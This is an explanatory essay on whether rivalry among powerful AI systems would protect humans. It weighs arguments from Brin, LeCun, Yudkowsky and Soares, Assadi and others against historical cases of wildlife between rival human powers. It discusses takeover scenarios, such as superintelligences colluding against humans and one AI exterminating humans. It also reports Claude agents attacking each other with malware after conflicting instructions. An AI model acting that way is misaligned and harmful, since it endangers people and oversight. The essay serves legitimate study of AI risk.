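# Whether rivalry among AI systems would protect humans

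## What it would mean for rivalry to protect humans

Rivalry among AI systems is one proposed safeguard against the dangers of powerful AI. Its supporters expect that many strong AIs with different goals would restrain one another, so none would be free to harm people. Critics answer that the AIs might succeed in restraining one another and still harm people.

The argument is mostly about superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than any human at nearly all mental tasks. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested that any advanced intelligence will try to survive and gather resources, since both help with many other goals. *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on future technologies, builds on that idea. People occupy land and use energy,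 so a misaligned superintelligence could have a reason to push them aside even if it bore them no ill will.

A multipolar world contains several powerful AIs or groups of AIs, none stronger than all the others together, while a unipolar world is dominated by one AI. Which one we get may depend on takeoff speed, or how fast AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability. The usual view is that a takeoff lasting days would let the first AI dominate before a second was ready, while one lasting decades would give many AIs time to develop.

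The best-known warnings concern a single AI that takes over. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for years that superintelligence would kill everyone, and some people reply that there will be many AIs, which will check each other. In a typical exchange, Kevin Lacker argued that people can live with a misaligned superintelligence because they already live with corporations and governments, which are smarter and more powerful than any individual. He suggested that people could make the AIs compete and set a few rules, such as a ban on violence. Matuschak's short 2023 note, *Can humanity live with a misaligned ASI?*, replied that there was no particular reason the resulting balance of power should benefit humans or even avoid their destruction. Other critics make the same point by comparing humans to animals, which gain nothing from rivalry between human great powers.

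In late 2026 only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the leading developers in September to slow down, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and, more cautiously, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind co-signed, according to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. Rivalry between companies is different from rivalry between AI systems, because competing firms could build AIs with much the same goals, and copies of one firm's model can fight. Anthropic gave three agents running its Claude model conflicting instructions for the same software project, without telling them about one another. They took one another for saboteurs and attacked with increasingly aggressive malware, in the account quoted by Brin (2026), in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas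 and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that human-level AI may arrive as societies of agents. If so, there could be several centres of power among the AIs in one company's data centres.

### The hopeful case

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, has argued for rivalry longer and in more detail than almost anyone, most fully in *AI and consciousness* (Brin, 2025). He argues that everyone is deluded about something, but people rarely share exactly the same delusions, so they can see each other's mistakes when they cannot see their own. For most of history, rulers silenced their critics and governed badly as a result. Courts, markets, science and a free press worked better because they got people to find fault with one another. Brin expects that AIs will also make mistakes and avoid criticism, and that humans will be too slow to follow their reasoning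 but other AIs will not. He would therefore reward AIs for exposing one another's errors and bad intentions, much as people hire lawyers to oppose other clever lawyers.

In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) lists the conditions under which rivalry among AIs would protect humans. The most powerful AIs must be separate individuals, because parts of one system cannot truly compete. AIs that inform on others must earn something they want, such as memory, processing power or access to resources in the physical world. An AI that grows large and behaves well may reproduce, but only by splitting into units small enough to keep the competition fair. Brin expects some AIs to cheat even under these conditions.

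This proposal needs a referee to hand out rewards and decide which accusations are true, and most of the difficulty lies there. Brin assumes that humans will not be able to judge such things unaided, so they would depend on the accusing AIs to explain the evidence honestly. That could still work if the AIs cannot agree on a common lie. It works less well once they are strong enough to take the memory and processors they would otherwise earn as rewards. *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (Brin, 2026) accepts that competitive systems soon fail without regulation and may be less stable than hierarchies. Brin hopes that AIs will see how much more creative open competition has been and choose to keep it going.

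By August 2026 Brin was calling competition under well-defined incentives the only conceivable route to a soft landing. In the same post, Brin warns that agents in a badly designed competition can also cooperate, for instance when they can all join in attacking the same prey. This also shows why people can infer so little about their own safety from the mere fact that AIs compete.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, has suggested a simpler form of protection. If someone built a malevolent general AI, people could build a narrow one whose only purpose was to destroy it. He argued that, given equal computing resources, the narrow AI would win because it could devote all of them to the fight, while the general AI would also be trying to take over the world. The full quotation in Muehlhauser shows that LeCun marked the passage as not really serious, so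 it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out plan. The argument is still coherent, but it requires the defender to have as much computing power as the attacker, start in time, and do what its makers intended. The last condition means that the makers have already solved the alignment problem for at least one very capable, if specialised, machine.

LeCun's more usual reason for wanting many AIs concerns people. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he worries that a few companies with proprietary systems would control everything the public reads and hears. He also doesn't think the larger danger is close. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he predicts that human-level AI will not come "for quite a while".

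The Foresight Institute's chapter relies on institutions for protection. It describes civilisation as a framework in which people and organisations with different aims make requests of each other and cooperate by choice. New AIs could join this framework, and any AI that was a small player among many would have a reason to uphold it, because the framework would let it draw on everyone else's work. The model is the US Constitution, which set offices against each other and aimed more to avoid tyranny than to find ideal rulers. The chapter also quotes Altman's expectation that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He compares this to human society, where most people are good and together contain the few who are not. His prediction assumes that most AIs behave well, so it offers no reassurance if most are misaligned. Another problem, which the chapter acknowledges, is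 that people keep agreements partly because they are poor at faking their motives, and AIs may be very good at it.

Part of the case for having many AIs rests on the dangers of having only one. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that also draws on Foresight's work, warns that a single controlling organisation could lock in its values permanently, attract ruthless people to the top, and fail all at once. The prospect of its victory might also lead rival nuclear powers to strike first. The essay grants that a multipolar world has dangers too, including repeated takeover attempts and the spread of AI-assisted weapons, and says only that it may be the lesser evil. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, has similar fears about concentrated power and would like developers to use their AIs to check one another's. Asked what would change this preference, Naam named a world in which one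 AI model by itself posed a material risk of extinction. People who worry about superintelligence think we should plan for that world, so they may disagree with Naam less than it seems.

### The polarity problem

In a draft paper, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein ask how likely a unipolar outcome is, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking general AI exists. They call this the polarity problem.

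Their basic model has two AIs. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second tries to complete a defence before the attack comes. Three lengths of time settle the result: the lag between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the second's, the time needed for an attack, and the time needed for a defence. One AI is left if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

If the second AI starts sixty days late and needs three days to defend itself, an attack that takes six days to prepare will come long before it is ready. If the attack takes seventy days, it will come too late, and both AIs will survive. The length of the takeoff cancels out, because the model assigns the same length to both AIs. (A fast takeoff could still matter if it produced an AI that needed less time to attack.) For someone who expects a lag of months but attacks and defences within days, the chance of a single winner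 is at least 92 percent in the paper's sample figures.

The inequality does not include humans. A successful defence means only that the second AI has protected itself. The paper gives a separate argument about whether it has also protected anyone else.

One argument for rivalry assumes that each new AI has a ten percent chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, the chance that the winner is aligned is about ten percent. If a large population of AIs survives, roughly a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and proponents of the argument think people are better off with those advocates than with a single ten percent chance. They add that even if most AIs are misaligned, humans might have influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

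The thought experiment's conclusion depends on how many friendly AIs are enough to protect humans. The paper refers to a "critical mass" but gives no figure. Suppose there are a hundred AIs of equal strength, each with an independent ten percent chance of being aligned. If one aligned AI can keep people safe, they are almost certainly safe. If it takes twenty, the chance of having that many is about 0.2 percent, far worse than the ten percent chance that a single AI would be aligned. Having more AIs makes the aligned share more likely to be close to ten percent, which helps only if ten percent is enough to keep people safe.

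Independence is a strong assumption too. Developers use similar methods and similar data, so a flaw in one AI may well appear in the others. In the extreme case, either all hundred are aligned or none are, and humanity is back to a ten percent chance however many AIs there are.

The paper's coalition argument does not explain what humans would bring to an alliance of superintelligences. Small states bring votes, bases or troops to theirs. The paper does acknowledge that humanity might end up as a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs, and that if such wars were likely enough, a single AI might be safer. It describes its preference for a multipolar world as tentative.

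### Three ways a rival could protect humans

These hopes rest on different mechanisms, and an objection that defeats one may leave another standing.

A rival AI might stop an attack on humans. LeCun's narrow AI is the clearest example, and Brin's informers would help stop an attack by raising the alarm. The protector must be strong enough to stop the attacker and have a motive to do so. The motive could be a reward, or fear that one AI might seize everything humans own and become strong enough to threaten the others. The rivals would have less to fear if they could divide human property evenly, or if humans owned too little to change the balance of power among the AIs.

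AIs might instead leave humans alone as a side effect of how they deal with one another. No AI would have to intervene for humans or think much about them. The AIs might keep general rules against theft to protect their own holdings, and those rules might happen to cover people too. Foresight's framework largely works this way. Its weakness is that the rules could keep the peace among AIs just as well without covering humans.

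A rival might also protect humans because it cares about them. This is the ten percent in the polarity paper. The protection here comes mostly from alignment, since a lone AI that cared about people would protect them without any rivals. Rivalry adds more chances that some AI cares, and a balance of power that may stop the others from destroying it. The caring AI must still be able to win something for humans when it bargains or fights with the others, and must be willing to give up other things it wants in order to do so.

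### How well humans might fare

There are also degrees of protection. At a minimum, people survive, on whatever terms. It is better if their property is secure, so that nobody takes their homes, land or savings without consent or fair payment. It is better still if they have a share in decisions, so that their wishes continue to affect what happens, including what happens to the rules that property depends on.

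Survival, wealth and political power don't always go together. Animals in a reserve survive but own nothing. A rentier, who lives off what he owns instead of working, may be rich under a government in which he has no say, but he stays rich only as long as that government finds it convenient.

Hopeful writers do not always mean the same kind of protection. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that humans are less likely to be disempowered in a multipolar world, which sounds like a claim about decisions, but their ten percent example is about humanity's chance of surviving. Foresight wants dealings that leave each party better off by its own standards, which requires at least that people's property is safe. Brin asks for more. In his 2025 essay, competing AIs keep getting better at explaining to people the moral choices that are still up to humans, though by January 2026 the system was to include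 humans "to whatever extent we are capable". Among superintelligences that extent could be very small, and people might then keep their lives and savings but have almost no say in what happened to either.

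## The comparison with animals among rival human powers

Critics who compare humans to animals are making an argument with three premises:

1. Powerful AIs will stand to humans as humans stand to animals, in the respects that affect how the strong treat the weak.
2. Rivalry between human powers does not protect animals.
3. What protection animals do have comes from human values and tastes.

It follows that rivalry between powerful AIs would not by itself protect humans.

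The Cold War illustrates the second premise. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades preparing to destroy each other, but their rivalry did not protect the pigs in either country, because neither government had anything to gain by defending the other's pigs.

The third premise deals with the exceptions. Dogs often live well in countries at war, and many governments protect rare birds. These animals are treated well because people like them, and people would like them just as much if there were only one government on Earth. An AI might be fond of humans in the same way, with or without rivals.

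The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Humans differ from animals in many ways, but only a few affect how a stronger party treats a weaker one. It matters whether the weaker party has anything to sell, how much damage it can do, whether it can make a bargain and keep it, and whether the strong see its fate as a warning about their own.

Each country's farmers use the pigs they have, and no other country objects, even though no treaty coordinates this. In the same way, each of several AIs could take the land and power stations within its reach while remaining hostile to the others, as long as none of them thought protecting humans was worth a fight. The argument therefore doesn't require a single AI to win or all the AIs to ally against us.

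People leave many wild species alone most of the time, and AIs might leave people alone too. The argument is only that rivalry among AIs gives us no reason to expect this.

### Twenty superintelligences and the dodo

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in point 34 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He thought the obvious equilibrium (an arrangement that no party has reason to leave) was for the twenty to cooperate with one another and not with humanity. He argued that humans cannot take part in agreements that depend on reading a superintelligence's code, because they cannot reason reliably about that code.

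The next point on his list gives an example of such an agreement. One AI wants as many staples as possible and designs tiny machines. Another wants paperclips and has the job of checking the designs. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that let its designs through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has an excellent reason to accept. Humans might welcome a similar deal, but they could not tell a real offer from a trick.

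Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it is hard to predict whether there will be several comparable AIs, since one might dominate or several might merge. Even if several exist and keep something like property law among themselves, Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect that law to cover humans. Human societies give animals only the legal rights that suit human values and tastes, such as limited laws about pets and ecosystems, and they never treated the dodo as having property rights. They argue that two AIs dividing up the world would have no need to assign most of it to humans, who could not put up much of a fight and would seem little more than statues to AIs that think so fast.

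This reasoning claims both that humans would have too little to offer and that they would be unable to check what the AIs offered them. Having too little to offer seems the more serious problem, because a party that cannot verify a deal can still benefit from one if somebody wants it to. Patients go to surgeons whose reasoning they cannot follow, and whales are protected by treaties they took no part in negotiating.

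Humans could still be at a great disadvantage, because AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds and see whether a partner is honest. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if this proves too hard, AIs might redesign themselves to be easy to read, or two AIs might jointly supervise the building of a third that both trust. A human invited to join such a project probably could not propose a trustworthy design or detect a rigged one.

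Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, doubts that inspection would work so well. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to reach a bargain if one of them cannot reveal its strength without losing an advantage or cannot commit to keeping the bargain later. Assadi argues that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so exchanging them would not settle every doubt. An AI would also have to verify that its rival was actually running the code it had shown. One maker of a jointly built AI might hide a back door in it, and less sophisticated parties might be unable to inspect the AI.

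These are good reasons to think that AIs would keep distrusting one another to some degree, but weaker reasons to think that humans could join in. If sophisticated AIs can miss a hidden back door, humans will miss it more often.

Rivals can also exclude a weaker party simply because they talk to each other more often than they talk to it. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* illustrates this with a pre-industrial tribe whose territory is wanted by two industrial nations. The nations hate each other far more than they hate the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation lead the other into a trap, in return for protection and a share of the proceeds. The nation considers this a decent offer. But before its next meeting with the tribe, it meets its enemy many times, and it hints at the offer to win a point in another dispute. The enemy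 grows suspicious, so the trap loses much of its value, and the enemy makes a counter-offer better than anything the tribe could propose. The tribe loses because it is absent from most of the meetings, even though neither nation set out to form an alliance.

A commenter on the essay objected that real colonial powers fought one another constantly and cooperated very little, while local peoples picked sides. This is a fair objection to the story, but it does less to weaken the comparison with animals, which never depended on cooperation between the rivals. It also raises a question about the first premise, because the tribe could offer its knowledge of the land. If humans are more like the tribe than like the pigs, some of them might do quite well as allies of one AI against another.

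### Four scenarios

One natural objection to Yudkowsky's list, raised in an online discussion, is that AIs that develop slowly will do so under human laws and norms, and by the time they are superintelligent they may have settled habits of cooperation that include humans. One commenter answered with four scenarios that all start from a world in which many AIs have goals such as making paperclips, and each would like to be rid of anyone who wants something else. These AIs are too weak to win a fight against humanity, so they obey the law and take part in a thriving economy.

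Then one of the AIs might discover a technology, perhaps nanotechnology, that can kill all humans and destroy every rival. The commenter expected that AI to use the technology and take over, however well it had behaved until then. In this scenario, rivalry only delays the familiar outcome of a single winner.

Alternatively, the AI might have this power but have already bound itself by a promise not to attack parties that can read its code, confirm the promise, and verifiably make the same promise in return. Some or all of the other AIs can do this, but humans cannot.

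Even without a new weapon, the AIs' combined power could grow past humanity's, and they could agree to cooperate with their equals against anyone weaker. Their years under human law would not prevent this, because if they find that kind of legal system useful, they can negotiate a new one for use after the humans are dead.

The most important scenario here is one in which an AI becomes able to kill all humans but not its rivals. The commenter predicted that it would kill the humans and then go on competing or collaborating with the other AIs. Humans would die even though the AIs had not needed to conspire and their rivalry had preserved the balance of power among them.

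Such an AI would have to find the attack worth its while:

gain from removing humans > cost of the attack + cost of its rivals' response.

The gain could include safety as well as land and energy. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan suggested that early AIs would want to kill us mainly because we might stop them or build other AIs with different goals.

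Nearly all the protection that people expect from rivalry is in the last term. Rivals might respond because they were fond of humans or did business with them. They might fear that the attacker would grow too strong, or see the attack as a sign of how it would one day treat them. Even rivals with no interest in humans might strike while the attacker was busy. If the comparison with animals holds, these motives add very little protection, just as no country goes to war over another's slaughterhouses. The commenter did not argue for that separately, so the scenario is more an illustration of the argument than additional evidence for it.

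The attack itself might use up a lot of the attacker's resources. A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* appeals to the view, held by many social scientists, that rational, well-informed parties who can negotiate usually lose and risk more by war than by trade. This is more reassuring about parties that can hurt each other than about cases like farmers and livestock, where the animals can do the farmers little harm.

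Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein are more pessimistic about what happens by default. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they model humans and AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though the conflict would badly harm both. Their remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. They think that giving AIs only a right against needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little to keep humans safe, because it would give AIs nothing to trade with and so no particular reason to keep the peace.

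The original objector thought that the scenarios assumed a fast takeoff, and added that established law is hard to change even when individuals want to change it. The commenter replied that a decisive weapon need not come from a sudden jump in intelligence, since humans invented nuclear weapons by slowly accumulating knowledge. That seems right about weapons, but it doesn't show that AIs could easily replace the laws they had developed under, which the scenario without a new weapon requires.

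### Chimpanzees, ants and bees

Discussions of the first premise often start with the observation that humans are cleverer than chimpanzees and control the chimpanzees' future almost completely. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that this is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are smarter than the lions and leopards they live alongside, yet they do not dominate them and are fairly often killed, so extra intelligence does not reliably bring control. Humans seem to have crossed some threshold that chimpanzees have not, and whether AIs will cross another is an open question.

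Several commenters on that essay thought the threshold was the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations. One concluded that there was no further threshold to cross, because a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, and AIs could only do it faster. But doing it much faster may have the same effect as crossing another threshold. Another commenter imagined waking up for one day each month while everyone else carried on as usual. After a few days awake, the sleeper would be overwhelmed by events despite being as intelligent as before.

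When people hope that AIs will trade with us, others sometimes reply that we do not trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) took the reply literally and estimated what hiring ants to clean would cost. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if the food is sugar, so Grace supposes that they would work for $5 a day. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, a million ants could clear about seventy grams of crumbs a day, more than Grace would expect to find on the floor of a small cafeteria. Light cleaning by humans costs around $35 an hour. Ants would be even better value inside pipes and on the outsides of tall buildings.

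In Grace's view, we do not hire ants because we cannot tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Both sides would benefit from even a very simple bargain, in which the ants left the house and got a plate of honey in the garden. AIs can talk to us, so the main obstacle to trading with ants will not apply to them.

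Grace cautions that ants can do many things humans cannot, but humans may eventually no longer be able to do many things AIs cannot. We would then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us. Grace answers that even an unskilled creature can sometimes add value by moving out of the way, but nobody will pay it more to move than they would spend removing it by force. The ants get honey because killing them is a nuisance, and if it took no effort, kindness would be the only reason to give them any.

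Bees have done fairly well out of humans without being able to talk to them, which complicates the comparison. Humans could perhaps wipe bees out, but have good reason to look after them because they pollinate crops. Similarly, Ethiopian wolves roam among gelada monkeys and leave the young ones alone, even though the young would be easy prey. They apparently do this because the monkeys help them find rodents.

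So the third premise needs to be broadened slightly to "animals do well when people like them or find them useful." This change doesn't support the claim that rivalry protects animals, since a country needs pollination whether or not it has enemies. Being useful also doesn't always help an animal, since people find pigs extremely useful and kill them for meat.

Orangutans, by contrast, are good at things that humans are not, yet they have gained almost nothing from humanity's long history of voluntary exchange because they cannot take part in it. Grace could reasonably attribute this to the lack of a common language. Chess suggests that a common language may not be enough, since people communicate easily with chess programs, yet the best player in the world is a program working alone, not with a person. People also make systematic mistakes, which a superintelligence could learn to exploit,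 so even trades they entered freely might leave them worse off.

Rivalry does help people who have something to sell. If two AIs want the same person's work, they must bid against each other, which raises the wage. But if the work is worth nothing to either of them, their rivalry makes no difference.

In an online discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, one of its authors wrote that lasting trade depends on whether humans keep an absolute or a comparative advantage in producing some goods. An absolute advantage means being better at the job, while a comparative advantage means giving up less to do it, which is possible even for someone who is worse at everything. This is why a lawyer who types quickly may still hire a typist.

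Comparative advantage means that both parties can gain more from trade than from having no dealings, but one may gain even more by taking the other's resources. Suppose a plot of land can either feed a worker who produces $5 worth of goods a day or support machines that produce $100 worth. An AI would gain something by hiring the worker, but much more by removing the worker and using the land for machines.

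### The ice cream seller and the pig

Assadi accepts Grace's account of the ants and adds an example from human business. Amazon has legal structures and internal software that a man selling ice cream on the beach might not understand even after ten years of lessons, yet it does not take his ice cream. Assadi infers that people can take part in whatever level of commerce they understand, as long as everyone started out in the same property system. Ants understand no level of commerce, but humans understand the basic level, which is enough to keep them alive and make them rich.

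The example shows that a huge gap in sophistication is not enough to cause expropriation, the taking of property without consent or fair payment. But the seller has advantages that humans may lack. Tourists want his ice cream and, more importantly, he and Amazon are both subject to a state that could punish either of them. If no state or other authority could punish the strongest AIs, Amazon's good behaviour would be a poor guide to theirs.

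On AXRP, Filan replied with the example of pigs, which cannot understand a joint-stock company but do more or less understand not wanting to die. People kill them anyway, so being able to grasp a right is evidently not enough to get it. Assadi answered that animals do not reciprocate. Wild hogs, cattle and horses all sometimes kill people, and only their small size stops chickens from doing the same.

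Filan thought this was the wrong kind of reciprocity. Assadi argues more broadly that AIs will spare humans for fear of setting a precedent that stronger AIs might later follow. By the same logic, people ought to spare pigs so that AIs will spare people, however the pigs behave. Assadi conceded that people are not sparing pigs, but thought there were relevant differences. Pigs are unusually good to eat, whereas human bodies contain very little of the matter that humans control, so an AI would give up almost nothing by leaving them intact. Also, most people have never considered how future AIs might judge them, while AIs will know that other AIs are coming.

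Assadi wondered whether this argument was a reason to become a vegetarian again. Filan had the impression that people who work on AI risk are more likely to be vegetarian than the general population, but that most of them still eat meat. They have thought about powerful successors more than almost anyone, so their diet is some evidence that foresight alone does not protect the weak. The evidence is not strong, because one person's diet is unlikely to affect how a future AI behaves, whereas other AIs would find it hard to overlook the seizure of all human property.

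The point about bodies is less comforting than it sounds because, as Filan noted, people need more than their bodies to live. Sloths are no danger to anyone and few people want to eat them, but people still cut down the forests they live in. Optimists can reply that humans ignore plankton and mostly swim away from jellyfish, and that such relations are far more common than extermination. That is true if one counts species, but plankton and jellyfish occupy little that humans want, whereas humans live on farmland and own the power stations and data centres that AIs would need early on.

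### A level of coordination closed to humans

AXRP's guest and host also disagreed about how long the ability to talk will be enough. Language and trade let humans work together in ways that ants could not join. Filan asked whether AIs might gain an ability as far beyond language as language is beyond an ant's signals. Humans were the first species on Earth to build a technological civilisation, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had already found every important way of cooperating.

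One candidate is the ability to simulate a partner accurately. Assadi could see the appeal of running a copy of a prospective business partner through a thousand situations to find out whether he would commit fraud. But Assadi thought humans could take part too, through digital copies of their brains or models trained on human data. If simulating humans were more expensive than simulating AIs, that might be a reason not to employ humans. It would be a weaker reason to exclude them from property altogether, given how much capital they would own.

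Assadi also replied that some AIs might make the leap while others did not, and that the ones left behind would have the same reason to worry as humans. Assadi added that people might upgrade themselves too, but Filan expected upgrades to be easier for AIs, since their makers can design them with upgrades in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares, in If Anyone Builds It, think it unrealistic that augmented humans could compete with superintelligences.

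Filan could not say much about what else the new ability might be and admitted that this was a bit of a dodge. This is forgivable, because a creature on the wrong side of such a divide would struggle to describe the other side. But the argument relies on a single earlier leap, as the comparison with chimpanzees does. It makes a new divide plausible but gives little evidence of how likely one is.

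### If human labour is worthless

If AIs can eventually do every job so cheaply that nobody would pay a human to do one, humans would lose the kind of protection that bees have, along with anything they might gain from AIs bidding for their work. Some differences between humans and animals would remain.

People could still talk to the AIs, so they could sell their land before somebody seized it, agree to move elsewhere, or warn an AI that one of its projects was about to poison them. Grace is right that this ability is valuable, and ants would be much better off with it. But what people got for their land would still depend on whether the AIs regarded them as its owners.

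Humans could also keep promises, including a promise not to fight, but that promise is valuable only if fighting would hurt the AIs. On AXRP, Assadi observed that insurgents have often done serious damage to much stronger enemies. Filan added that as the AIs' property became more valuable, humans would have more to destroy, unless the AIs also became much better at guarding it. Rivalry could make even minor sabotage matter, since a few losses could leave an evenly matched AI weaker than its enemies. It could also make the AI more eager to stop the saboteurs, and Assadi was not at all optimistic about humans who took up anti-AI terrorism.

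The largest remaining difference is that humans would start out with legal property, which animals never had. Humans own nearly everything of value on Earth, and the first powerful AIs will start work in an economy that already runs on human law. Assadi imagines humans living entirely off their property, and thinks AIs would still respect it to keep their own secure. Filan was sceptical, because the usual reasons for property rights are that they help people coordinate useful work and encourage them to invest, and neither seems to apply to owners who produce nothing. The treatment of animals does little to settle this disagreement, because humans never joined an economy that animals had built.

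## How animals and weaker peoples fared between rival human powers

History can help answer whether rivalry between human powers protects animals. Many weaker peoples have also lived between stronger rivals. They resemble humans among AIs more closely than animals do, because they could talk to the rivals, trade with them, sign treaties and fight back.

### Wildlife in African wars

War brings guns and hungry people, but it also drives out farmers, loggers and miners, so it could in principle be good for wild animals. Studies of single places had found both harm and benefit when the ecologists Joshua Daskin and Robert Pringle tried to measure the overall effect in *Warfare and wildlife declines in Africa's protected areas* (2018).

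Daskin searched nearly 500 sources for places where someone had counted the same species at least twice between 1946 and 2010, and calculated how its numbers had changed. He then used databases of armed conflict to find how often there had been fighting in each place. The pair ended up with 253 populations of 36 species, from antelopes to elephants, in 126 protected areas across 19 countries, according to Princeton University's *The ecological costs of war in Africa* (2018).

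Some 71 percent of Africa's protected areas saw at least one conflict in those years. Animal populations held steady in peacetime, but they shrank in places with as little as one year of conflict every two to five decades, and almost all of them shrank where fighting was most frequent. The frequency of conflict predicted population changes better than any other factor in the study. The number of people killed, drought and mining had no detectable effect.

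If the battles themselves did the damage, bloodier wars should have been worse for wildlife, and the result about deaths suggests they weren't. Daskin's educated guess is that war mostly harms animals by weakening the institutions that look after them. Rangers leave, nobody enforces the hunting laws, and soldiers and hungry civilians shoot whatever they can eat or sell.

Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique lost more than 90 percent of its wildlife to a war of independence and a long civil war. Displaced people kept hunting there for years after the peace. Park staff, the government and a non-profit then suppressed illegal hunting and created jobs for villagers, and wildlife has recovered to about 80 percent of its pre-war level. This fits the view that animals depend on human values for protection, because Gorongosa's animals did well when people who wanted to protect them securely controlled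 the park, and did badly when war ended that control.

This evidence has gaps, partly because biologists prefer to work in safe places. Daskin and Pringle (2022), in *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife*, note that just five countries supply 81 percent of the African large-mammal data in one widely used database. Many of the wars were also civil wars, which differ from a long standoff between great powers, when rangers might stay at their posts. So the study is good evidence that armed conflict harms animals, but weaker evidence about the effects of peaceful competition.

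Other research mostly supports this conclusion. *Resource Wars and Conflict Ivory* (Beyers, Hart and colleagues, 2011) compared surveys from before and after the civil war in the Democratic Republic of Congo and found that the number of elephants in one forest reserve had fallen by nearly half. Between 1992 and 2015, tropical forests disappeared two to four times as fast in areas with conflict as in peaceful ones, though that comparison did not account for differences in population density.

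Sometimes people in a conflict kill animals because the other side values them. Charcoal producers controlled by Congolese militias killed endangered mountain gorillas to try to destabilise the national park that protected them.

### Refuges between enemies

The best-known exception is the Korean Demilitarized Zone, a strip about 250 kilometres long and four wide that has separated the two Koreas since the armistice of 1953. Mines and soldiers keep almost everybody out, and white-naped cranes, Asiatic black bears and a goat-like animal called the Amur goral live there. Each government wanted to keep the other's army out, not to help the animals, but this kept out farmers and hunters too. The refuge has lasted more than seventy years because the standoff has continued.

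The American West may once have had much larger refuges of this kind. Researchers at Oregon State University compare them with the Korean zone. In August 1806, returning from the Pacific, the explorer William Clark noted that in the country between warring nations "the greatest numbers of wild animals are to be found". The palaeoecologists Paul Martin and Christine Szuter argued in 1999 that war explained the pattern, because skilled hunters made game scarce near home but did not linger on contested land for fear of attack. According to the Union of International Associations' *Preserving game in war zones*, one such area covered 46,000 square miles of what is now Montana. Farther west, Clark's party found so little game that they ate 195 dogs and some of their horses.

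Lyman and Wolverton (2002) re-examined the argument in *The Late Prehistoric–Early Historic Game Sink in the Northwestern United States* and found it too simple. Climate and habitat also affected where bison and elk were plentiful, so war probably explains only part of what Clark saw.

Peace could end such a refuge. Bison once sheltered along the Arkansas River, in land between hostile nations. In 1840 the Cheyenne and Arapaho made peace with the Comanche and Kiowa, and hunters from both sides moved in. During the war in Colombia, armed groups required people to leave up to 30 percent of the forest standing, partly to hide the fighters and their coca. After the government and the main rebel group made peace, fires in protected areas that rebels had controlled rose by 600 percent between 2017 and 2018. Even so, Daskin and Pringle judge that the war was on balance bad for Colombia's forests,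 since ranchers, miners and coca growers cleared much land during it.

These refuges worked because a deer was not worth risking a hunter's life. Land mines can also keep hunters out, and *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa*, a study of Angola, describes mined areas as potential game refuges. Elephants multiplied during Zimbabwe's war of the 1970s, allegedly because the bush had become too dangerous even for ivory poachers. An AI that could send cheap, replaceable machines into contested land would have less reason to stay out.

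A refuge can outlast a conflict if someone wants to keep it. Malaysia made a state park out of forest near the Thai border that had been off limits to civilians and industry during earlier fighting. By then, the animals were safe because the government had chosen to protect them.

### Antarctica and the whales around it

Rival governments set Antarctica aside deliberately, though not mainly to protect its animals. By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them later. All nine, with three others, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It froze the territorial claims, banned military bases and nuclear explosions, and let the signatories inspect each other's stations.

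The governments gave up little, since nobody knew of anything in Antarctica worth digging up. In return, each could be fairly sure that its enemies were not building a missile base there. The treaty mentioned wildlife only in passing. In 1964 the signatories agreed on rules to protect birds and seals, and in 1991 they agreed to ban mining, but scientists and environmental campaigners did more to bring about both measures than the Cold War did. The treaty has lasted more than sixty years.

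The Antarctic Treaty did not protect the whales in the surrounding ocean. When Britain, Norway, Japan and the Soviet Union signed it, their whaling fleets were competing with one another and with the Dutch. An international commission had limited the total Antarctic catch since the 1940s but had not divided it between countries. The season closed when the fleets together reached the limit, so each company bought faster ships and killed as many whales as it could before the others did. The commission also counted one blue whale as equal to two fin whales or six sei whales, which made the largest animals the most efficient to hunt. The Soviet fleet also cheated on an enormous scale.

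Biologists estimate that there were about 239,000 Antarctic blue whales before industrial whaling and about 360 in the early 1970s. Much of the killing took place before the Second World War, when whaling was even less regulated.

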